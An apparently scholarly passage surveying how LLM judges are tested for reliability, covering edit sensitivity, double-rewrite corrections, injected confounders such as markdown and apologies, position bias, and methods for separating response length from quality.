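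| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Even the best judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to change its verdict after more than two in five of the edits that mattered. It was also noisy, giving the same sentence exactly the same score only 41% of the time. But noise can't explain its high R, because it changed its verdict after only 8% of the neutral edits.

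All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits than to strength edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The gap averaged 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). However, the judges detected the deletion of a finding's conditions, a strength edit, more often (0.379) than a wider population, a scope edit (0.299). They detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often (0.210). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the edits by the kind of words that change fits the results about as well.

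The R of 0.319 may not hold for judges in general. The seven models are mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their developers' ranges. The edits were also deliberately tiny, and larger changes are easier to notice. The annotators compared the two versions side by side, while the judges' verdicts came from scores for individual sentences, which may be a harder task. Some judges' scores were also coarser than others'. GLM-4.7-Flash's scores allowed only two usable cut-offs, so Chen and colleagues could not trade its unusually high S for a higher R.

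A more serious gap in the figure for S is that it does not cover length. Two of the five planned types of neutral edit made sentences longer. One padded the wording, and the other added a clause that restated something already named. Chen and colleagues excluded both because annotators did not agree enough on whether the edits were neutral. Agreement was 0.689 for the padding and 0.404 for the added clause, below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance.

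Part of the problem was bad editing by the model, which padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" that sound like filler but add a claim. An automatic filter fixed most of this, but the annotators still disagreed. One held that describing something more precisely changes what the sentence claims, while the other two almost never did. Other constructs would have the same problem, because it is hard to make a response longer without adding to its content.

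A September 2026 study by Hassell and colleagues tested newer judges. It made neutral and harmful edits to the response, the user's question or the judge's instructions. On MT-Bench conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its grade after about 6% of the neutral edits and lowered it after 63% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gemma 3 4B was the most stable of the three judges, changing its grade after less than 3% of the neutral edits, but also the least sensitive, lowering it after only 47% to 53% of the harmful ones.

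The detection rates on MT-Bench may be somewhat too high. Hassell and colleagues allowed a judge's score to change by up to one point on the ten-point scale after a neutral edit, but counted any drop after a harmful edit as a detection. Random variation of half a point could therefore raise the detection rate without lowering invariance. Their mathematics test avoids this problem because the judge only answers "correct" or "incorrect". On that test, GPT-5.6 Luna graded at least 96% of the original solutions correctly, but detected only 41% to 55% of the harmful edits.

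### When an edit goes wrong

All of these figures depend on the edits doing what they should. Suppose a share q of the construct edits fails, leaving the construct as it was, and the judge treats these like neutral edits. Then

measured R = (1 − q) × true R + q × (1 − S)

If the true R is 0.80, S is 0.95 and one edit in five fails, the measured R is 0.65, so editing errors make the judge look worse than it is. Edits meant to be neutral that accidentally change the meaning similarly lower the measured S, because the judge is right to change its verdict after them.

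This makes some results hard to interpret. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had the small model Mistral-7B write pairs of medical answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have given the two answers opposite verdicts, but did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers checked the pairs but accept that badly constructed answers may have contributed to this result. Without a count of the faulty pairs, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the judge and how much to Mistral-7B's answers.

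Edits meant to be neutral often change the meaning. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), models rewrote prompts in the style of people who speak English as a second language. Human checkers found that the rewrites kept the core content only 60% to 73% of the time, depending on the setting. These edits were to prompts, not responses, but if response edits were this unreliable, a judge would seem unstable whenever it correctly changed its score because the meaning had changed.

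Using other models to filter out bad edits helps, but it also removes good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or service. Labels from other workers showed which edits had failed. Two models screened the edits, and an edit survived only if both accepted it. They rejected 84% of the failed edits, which raised the share of good edits from 83% to 94%. They also rejected half of the good edits, some for faults that the human labels did not cover. If the lost edits are mainly the subtle ones, the filter makes the test too easy, as it would have done in the study of scientific claims.

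For some constructs, running code can show whether two responses are equivalent or one is faulty. Usami and colleagues built 96 small coding tasks, each with a correct program, a differently written program that does the same thing, and a faulty one. They ran every program on every permitted input, so nobody had to judge whether two versions were equivalent. Three judges, with both the neutral and the strict prompt, declared a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, and all passed the threshold for choosing the correct program over the faulty one. However, the programs were simple, and no comparable check exists for flattery.

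### The double rewrite

A rewrite can change the intended construct and still mislead, because the model that writes it also leaves traces of its own style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change nothing but the construct. If the original contains errors and the rewrite doesn't, the rewrite may score higher only because the grader penalizes errors.

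Rewriting a response to change one property can change others too. One experiment showed this with film reviews by changing whether they began with a vowel, which should not affect the score. Typing errors were added only to reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, although the corrected errors could explain the difference.

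The remedy of Reber and colleagues is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original condition, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. In the example, GPT-4o changed the review so that it began with a vowel again. The errors did not come back, and the score stayed at −5.6. For a response that has the property, the two methods calculate:

single rewrite: score(original) − score(rewrite without the property) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

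double rewrite: score(second rewrite, with the property restored) − score(first rewrite, without it) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The same editor rewrote both texts in the second comparison, so the changes it tends to make cancel out. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from the true value, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For the sycophancy judge, the researcher would start with a sycophantic reply, have a model rewrite it to be honest, and then have the model rewrite the honest version to be sycophantic again. She would compare the judge's scores for the last two versions. She would also compare the scores for the first and last versions. Both are meant to be equally sycophantic, so a difference shows how much the rewriting model's style affects this judge's scores.

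Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions, both of which could fail in the sycophancy example. The first is that the editor's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o corrects typing errors in either direction, so those corrections meet this condition, but changes in length may not. If a model adds sentences whenever it makes a reply more flattering and cuts them whenever it makes one more honest, the second rewrite does not remove the difference in length.

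The second assumption is that the unintended changes shift the score by the same amount whether or not the property is present. This fails if a judge ignores exclamation marks in critical replies but treats them as a sign of flattery in friendly ones. It is also likely to fail with yes-or-no labels, because a small change in style can flip the label of a borderline reply but not that of a clear case. The method therefore suits judges that give a numerical score.

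The double rewrite also estimates an average effect, which differs from R. If a judge raises half of its scores by a point after an edit and lowers the other half by a point, the average effect is zero even though every score has changed.

Another check is to have a second model write the edits, as Hassell and colleagues did using Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. The choice of writer changed the results for neutral edits by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but changed the detection of harmful edits by 7.5 points. The largest difference was on mathematics, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of Qwen's harmful edits and 67.6% of Kimi's. R therefore depends on the edits as well as the judge, and a value measured with one writer's edits may not hold for another's.

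### Are constructed pairs like real responses?

Even when each edit is flawless, a set of planted errors can look convincing and still leave out many of the mistakes a judge will see from subject models in practice. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from education. Annotators took 84% of the model-written programs for real students' work and rated them as more plausible than the real ones. Yet the model mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes, two-thirds of them in two categories. The real errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the named categories.

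Pairs that test for sycophancy probably have the same problem. A model asked to write a flattering reply tends to produce obvious praise, whereas a real sycophantic reply may just leave out a criticism. A judge could catch nearly all of the obvious praise but few of the omissions.

Long records of AI agents at work are especially difficult to edit convincingly, because a change in one step has to be consistent with all the later steps. Dev and colleagues used a model to plant violations in 16 such records and had to correct 14 of them by hand, which they attribute mainly to the model's safety restrictions. Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge, caught 11 of the 16 violations and passed 15 of 16 records edited to comply with the rules.

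Researchers can instead look for natural pairs, as Usami and colleagues did when they selected existing answers of similar length. Such answers are realistic, but they differ in many ways besides quality, so a correct choice doesn't show which difference produced it. Constructed pairs identify the cause more clearly but may be too easy or too artificial. A researcher can compare the two kinds by having people label a sample of real replies. If her judge detects 90% of the planted flattery but only 60% of the flattery that people find in real replies, the planted examples are too easy, and her value of R overstates how well the judge will work.

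## What do injected confounders reveal?

Researchers can also edit responses to test whether one feature affects a judge's grades. If a researcher suspects that her judge favours headings, she can add them to responses that had none and see whether the grades rise. A feature added for this purpose is called an injected confounder. Common choices are markdown (symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type), a citation, a claim that most people prefer one answer, a label describing the author, and apologetic wording.

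The researcher takes responses whose grades she already knows, adds one irrelevant feature and has the judge grade them again. She also has the judge regrade the unaltered responses, because some verdicts change by chance.

Suppose the sycophancy judge picks the more honest reply in each of 100 pairs. The researcher adds headings to one reply in every pair, and 20 verdicts move towards the altered reply while 5 move away from it. The test for a preference uses only these 25 changed verdicts. If headings made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. A split of 13 to 12 would involve just as many changes but show no sign of a preference for headings. The other 75 pairs matter only for the size of the effect, a net shift of 15 verdicts in 100.

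This reasoning assumes that the altered reply originally won about as often as it lost. A verdict can't move towards a reply that has already won, so if the researcher altered mostly winners, chance alone would produce more moves away from the altered reply than towards it. Choosing at random which reply to alter avoids this problem.

The regraded pairs show how much change to expect without any edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this background:

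excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on plain repetition

If 25 of 100 verdicts change after headings are added, and 8 change when the judge grades the unchanged text again, the excess is 17 percentage points. This figure counts changes in both directions, so the researcher also needs to know how the 25 changes split, here 20 to 5, to tell which way the judge leans.

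### A catalogue from 2024 and its 2026 revision

The best-known set of these tests is in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which lists twelve biases and tests six judges. It reports how often each judge kept its verdict after an edit, and how often it did so when nothing had changed. The table gives some of the results for pairs of answers to everyday requests.

| Judge | No change | Claimed majority | Fake citation | Note on the author's identity |
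|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 63.8% | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 61.0% | 86.5% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts whether or not a note such as "female" or "refugee" was added, so those changes are not evidence of prejudice. Claiming that a majority favored one answer raised the rate by about 22 percentage points over the rate with no note.

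These models are now old, and the design had weaknesses that Lukassen and colleagues corrected when they reran nine of the tests in October 2026. The original data always showed the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues showed the better answer first in only half of the pairs. They added fake citations and padding to the better answer as well as the worse one. If a fake citation is always in the worse answer, a judge that penalises fake citations can't reach a wrong verdict by doing so.

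Their third change was to add a neutral note, "software engineer", as a control for the identity notes. Adding "refugee" to a prompt both names a group and inserts a sentence, so they used the neutral note to measure the effect of the insertion alone. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses opposed labels, marking unchanged responses as written by an old or a young author, or by a man or a woman.

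Lukassen and colleagues focused on typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They counted a bias only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the excess was above 5 points. All eight models were biased on at least three of twelve tests, and they were more biased than the ordinary language model judges of 2026. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Most tests mainly flipped verdicts the model was unsure of, so the measured bias depends on how close in quality the chosen pairs of answers are.

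### Markdown and plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effect of formatting by presenting the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 50 such pairs of answers on five kinds of question, and five judges compared each pair in both orders between April and June 2025. Because the content was the same, the correct verdict was always a tie. Style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Soumik also showed 30 of the pairs to two people and asked which version they would prefer to read and use.

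| Judge | Style bias, all questions | Mathematics | Creative writing | Markdown chosen in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | | | | 57% |

Four of the judges chose markdown far more often than the people did. GPT-4o came close to the human rate overall, but it preferred prose in creative writing and markdown in mathematics. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not remove it.

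The human check is weak evidence. One of the two annotators was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two coin tosses would. The judges' preferences were also stronger on these 30 pairs than on the full set. Llama chose markdown in 73% of them and prose in 3%, a score of 0.70, compared with 0.40 overall. The typical gap between judges and people is therefore probably smaller than the last column suggests.

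Another possibility is that markdown makes technical answers easier to read, which would explain why the preference was generally weakest in creative writing. Soumik doesn't break the human choices down by topic, so we can't tell from the check whether this explanation is right. As with length, a preference for markdown would be an error in a judge of correctness or sycophancy even if people shared it.

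### Apologies in front of unsafe answers

Apologies are a likely confounder for judges of safety. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge could match many human labels just by looking for apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they had the judges compare a response with a copy that had an added apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the other, they had the judges compare responses from two models, with the apology added to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also used both tests to measure the effect of presentation order. In the table, positive numbers show a preference, in percentage points, for the apology or for the first position.

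| Judge | Apology, same response | Apology, different models | Order, same response | Order, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |

When two responses differ only in an apology, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. The figure of 97 for GPT-4 Turbo therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. The shift of 15 points between different models is a better measure of how much the bias distorts comparisons in practice, and it is still large enough to make one of two equally safe models look safer.

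The injected apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", also states a refusal, although the full unsafe answer followed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat the sentence as irrelevant because the harmful content is still there, which is reasonable, but a judge may have been reacting to the apparent refusal. A bare "I'm sorry" would be a cleaner test of apologetic wording.

Fake citations raise the same difficulty. Most of the judges gave lower scores to responses that contained one, which is arguably correct. Before injecting a feature, a researcher should ask people whether it is irrelevant to the construct, as with any edit meant to be neutral.

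Agreement with human labels did not predict which judges would resist these features. The larger model in each family generally agreed with people more often but was not consistently more robust.

### Presentation order is always a confounder

Response order is a confounder in any pairwise comparison, even if nobody injects one. Published measurements of its effect seem to conflict. Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges and calls it negligible. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that swapping the order reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

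The two figures measure different things. Soumik's is the net preference for the first position between two identical texts. A judge can easily recognise these as a tie, so the test can miss position bias that appears when the texts differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4o had no preference for either position when the responses were the same, but order shifted win rates by 15 points when the responses came from different models. Order also affected verdicts on the roughly 400 real pairs from MT-Bench that Soumik tested. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, and the number of ties rose by 33 to 69, depending on the judge.

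The judges also differed in how often they reversed their verdicts when the order of a pair was swapped. Awuni and colleagues, who mainly studied whether judges favour their own family, used older open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each judged 1,164 pairs in both orders. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%.

### Why random noise can't explain more than 50%

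A high reversal rate might seem to show only that a judge is erratic. Awuni and colleagues use a short calculation to test this explanation. Suppose a judge has a stable preference for one response but is noisy, so that it picks that response with probability p each time, whatever the order. The verdict reverses if the judge picks the preferred response in the first order and the other one in the second, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

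reversal rate = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − ½(1 − 2p)²

A square is never negative, so the reversal rate can't exceed one half. It reaches one half only at p = 0.5, when the judge chooses at random. A judge that picks its preferred response 90% of the time would reverse 18% of its verdicts. The limit still holds if p varies from pair to pair, because an average of numbers no greater than one half is also no greater than one half.

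A judge that follows position behaves differently. If it picks whichever response comes first with probability q, regardless of content, a different response wins when it picks the first position both times or the second position both times:

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²

This is above one half for any q other than 0.5. A judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time would produce Gemma's 78.8%. Yi's 53.4% is weaker evidence because it is close to the limit and its 1,164 pairs come from only 194 prompts.

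A judge can reverse fewer than 50% of its verdicts when the order is swapped and still be biased by position. One that picked whichever response came first in 40% of pairs, and judged the rest perfectly, would reverse exactly 40% of its verdicts, all because of position. The direction of the reversals is more informative than the rate, because noise should favour the two positions about equally. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of judges on a set of graded summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split was much more even, at 68 to 38.

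### How large are order effects in newer judges?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias of 0.041 for the same Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. Across 16 judges in spring 2026, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Lukassen and colleagues report that the newer language model judges in their study hardly changed their verdicts after a swap.

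Results on long texts suggest that the problem is not solved. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found reversals in 55.6% of pairs for GPT-5.2 on one set of long outputs, which is more than independent noise alone can explain. The rate for GPT-4o mini on another set was 78.7%.

Much of the variation in how often judges reverse their choice when the order is swapped comes from how similar the responses are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare pairs of school reading passages and pairs of student essays that already had human ratings. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same passage in both orders for 66% of the pairs with the closest ratings and 96% of those with ratings furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that reversals between nearly equal texts do little harm when the aim is to rank texts. In their data, the accuracy of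 a judge's ranking correlated more strongly with its consistency on the furthest pairs (0.90) than with its overall consistency (0.56).

That argument depends on showing every pair in both orders. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the reading passages and 3% for the essays. If a researcher always put the new model's answer second, such a judge would help or hurt that answer in every close comparison, and she couldn't predict which from another task.

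The order of a rubric can also bias judges that grade one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings under a fixed rubric order with rankings averaged over different orders. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

### What averaging the two orders costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels a pure preference for position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on the tied pairs.

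The value of the exchange depends on whether the labels include ties. On MT-Bench, where people called 24% of Soumik's sample a tie, this rule slightly raised every judge's agreement with the human labels. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, though the other is superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong and the rule lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

Removing one bias can also expose another. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) averaged the scores of 50 judges over both answer orders, and accuracy rose on seven of eight benchmarks. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, it fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. In their explanation, a preference for position had partly hidden a preference for longer answers, which favors the wrong answer on that benchmark.

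### The Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness generates tests like these for a given judge and rubric. Dev and colleagues released the open-source program through the research organisation RAND in February 2026. It changes the blank lines, spacing or indentation of a response, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, and rewrites it to reverse the correct label. It also submits unaltered duplicates. A person can accept, correct or reject each generated response before the judge grades it.

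Dev and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges gave yes-or-no labels about harmful or dangerous content for HarmBench and FORTRESS, and scored school essays from one to six for Persuade. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected grade.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered duplicates | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
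| Layout changes (three tests) | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Reversed label | 63.3% | 50.0% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than changes of wording or meaning. Comparison with unaltered duplicates supports this only in part. On Persuade, the judges did about as badly on unaltered essays as on reformatted ones, so layout can't be the main reason for the low scores. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered the scores by about 7 to 18 points. On FORTRESS, layout changes lowered the scores by 1 to 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered them by 26. Each test used only about ten responses, so any of these differences could shrink or disappear in a larger study.

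The FORTRESS column also shows that invariance is not enough by itself. When responses were rewritten to deserve the opposite label, the judges gave that label to only half of them.

### What does a pass mean?

A judge that passes is robust to the features the researcher tested, in the form and at the strength she tested them. Ye and colleagues found that a fake web address disturbed verdicts less than a fake book reference or quotation. Changing the order of the answers also had a larger effect when judges chose among three or four answers instead of two, and most judges then kept their verdict less than half the time. A judge that passed with two answers and a fake web address could therefore fail with four answers and a fake book reference.

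A judge that passes may also be biased by features that nobody thought to test. For the sycophancy judge, the researcher can reduce this risk by first measuring how her subject models' replies differ. If one model uses three headings per reply and the other uses none, she should inject three headings. If one opens with thanks and the other doesn't, she should also test thanks, after checking that people don't consider it flattery.

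## How is response length separated from quality?

A longer answer may earn a higher grade because it merely looks more thorough, or because it contains more of what the user needs. Researchers should remove the effect of length from the grades in the first case, but doing so in the second would also remove part of the quality they want to measure.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts. A's answer is longer on 800 of them, and the judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time, whatever its quality. A therefore wins 65% of the comparisons in which it is longer and 35% of those in which it is shorter:

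A's win rate = 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%

A looks better than B, although the judge's choices do not depend on quality at all. To correct this, the researcher can calculate A's win rate separately in the two groups and give them equal weight:

length-balanced win rate = (65% + 35%) / 2 = 50%

Suppose instead that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the longer answer really is better on 65% of prompts because it covers more. The win rates in the two groups would be the same, but now A's 59% would be correct and the balanced figure of 50% would hide a real advantage. The researcher can't distinguish these two situations from win rates and word counts alone. She needs other evidence, such as human labels or pairs of answers whose length and content she controls.

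### When length stands in for completeness

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that a simple correlation between length and grades can mislead. Versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, most of which came with an official answer or scoring guide. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, where 1 would mean that a longer answer always scored higher.

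The same two models had written the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Luna about 230, yet their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. With both models at their high reasoning setting, the shorter answers scored 0.055 higher. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, an answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better. A wordier style adds characters without covering more criteria, so it does not raise the score.

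This explanation is plausible, but equal averages don't rule out a length bias. If Claude Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have made up the difference. No person graded the answers to check this.

Sometimes length and quality go together so closely that calculation can't separate their effects. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of methods for assessing quality, the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People preferred that output in only 66.9% of their comparisons, so they weren't always choosing the longer one. Because the output built to be better was almost never shorter, the researchers generated new outputs at chosen lengths, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the quality too.

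### Padding an answer without adding content

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues chose 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed the test if it preferred the padded answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly returned a tie when given two identical answers. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

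The repetitive-list test assumes that the padding adds nothing of value, which is reasonable when every added item repeats an existing one. But repetition also makes an answer worse, so a judge that penalises repetition can pass the test and still favour longer answers that read well.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which GPT-4 Turbo judged its own answers. When it compared its ordinary answers with the same text pasted three times, the tripled versions won less than half of the comparisons. But when GPT-4 Turbo wrote more detailed answers, they beat the ordinary ones about two-thirds of the time. The repetition test alone would have suggested that this judge did not reward length.

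Padding that reads naturally would be a harder test, but it is difficult to write without changing what the answer claims.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to compare only answers of similar length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this for most of its bias tests by keeping only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the preferred one. Length can still have a large effect within a limit like this. A stricter limit reduces the possible effect but discards more pairs.

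The pairs that remain after matching by length may also be unrepresentative. Suppose model A writes long worked solutions to mathematics problems but is as brief as model B on everything else. Matching would discard most of the mathematics pairs, so the result would mainly describe how the two models compare on other questions.

Hu and colleagues create new reference answers so that they can compare answers of similar length without discarding any. They started from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer by GPT-4 Turbo. These references average 364 words, and the judge uses the same one however long the model's answer is. Their version, AdapAlpaca, has five references for each instruction, in bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a 150-word answer with the reference from the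 0–200 band and a 500-word answer with the one from the 400–600 band.

Behind the method is a theory of what judges reward. Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer, as the judge perceives it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. It is estimated with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds to the question. In a test of the theory, GPT-4 Turbo wrote biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same information mass as its ordinary ones, and these lost most of their comparisons. When the prompts changed only the amount of detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

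If this theory is right, length raises grades mainly because longer answers contain more information. Information is often part of what makes an answer good, which is a reason to be cautious about removing the effect of length. AdapAlpaca still holds length roughly constant, so that a model can't win just by writing more. It therefore measures how good an answer is for its length rather than how good it is overall.

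The method is useful when training changes both the quality and the length of a model's answers. Hu and colleagues applied it to TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the largest model, training lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 percentage points, or 7.0 points with matched references. For the smallest model, matching the references reduced the gain from 4.7 to 3.2 points. The difference could be length bias or credit for useful information in the longer answers.

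AdapAlpaca's length bands are wide enough that an answer and its reference can still differ in length. References in the first band average 146 words, so a 20-word answer is compared with a much longer one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a fixed length can also affect quality. The 600–800-word references won 71.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, while the 800–1,000-word references won only 67.0%. If the longest references are worse because they were padded to reach the required length, a model that writes at that length is compared with weaker answers.

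### Estimating the length effect with a regression

Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, leave the answers as they are and correct the win rate afterwards. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference answers. To estimate it, they fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

probability that the model's answer wins = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction)

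The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The "model" term is the model's general advantage over the reference, and the "instruction" term adjusts for how hard each instruction is. In the middle term, d is the model's answer length minus the reference length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less once the difference is large. Each model has its own fitted φ, which gives the strength and direction of the length effect.

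The researchers then set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

In the example with models A and B, if the length differences are large, tanh is close to 1 when A's response is longer and close to −1 when it is shorter. The fitted φ would then be about 0.62, because logistic(0.62) = 65% and logistic(−0.62) = 35%. The model term would be zero, so A's length-controlled win rate would be 50%, the same as its length-balanced win rate.

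The two methods differ more when one group is small. If a model's answers were longer than the baseline's on 98% of AlpacaEval's instructions, the length-balanced win rate would give half the weight to the remaining 16 or so instructions. A few unusual verdicts could then change the result by several points. The regression is more stable because it fits one curve to all the verdicts.

This stability depends on the curve having the right shape. If a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the reference, the regression has few examples near equal length and must extrapolate. It also assumes that length has the same effect on every instruction, although extra words may help an essay and harm the answer to a yes-or-no question. For any one model, the curve can only rise or only fall with length, so it can't fit a pattern like GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on the AdapAlpaca references, which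 became more favorable up to about 700 words and then less favorable.

### Does the correction bring judges closer to people?

Yann Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

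The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 means an identical order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for a real improvement is moderate (p = 0.07).

The increase in agreement with Arena rankings suggests that the judge gave length more weight than Arena users did. If users had rewarded length as strongly, removing its effect from the judge's scores should have moved the two rankings further apart. But Arena votes are an imperfect standard, because users may also respond to surface features.

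A regression that controls for length can also overrate a model whose short answers are bad. Yann Dubois and colleagues describe a developer who cuts every answer down to a few characters, except for the good ones that are about as long as the reference. The model then loses whenever its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of φ, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. The same error could arise without cheating if a model's short answers leave out something important.

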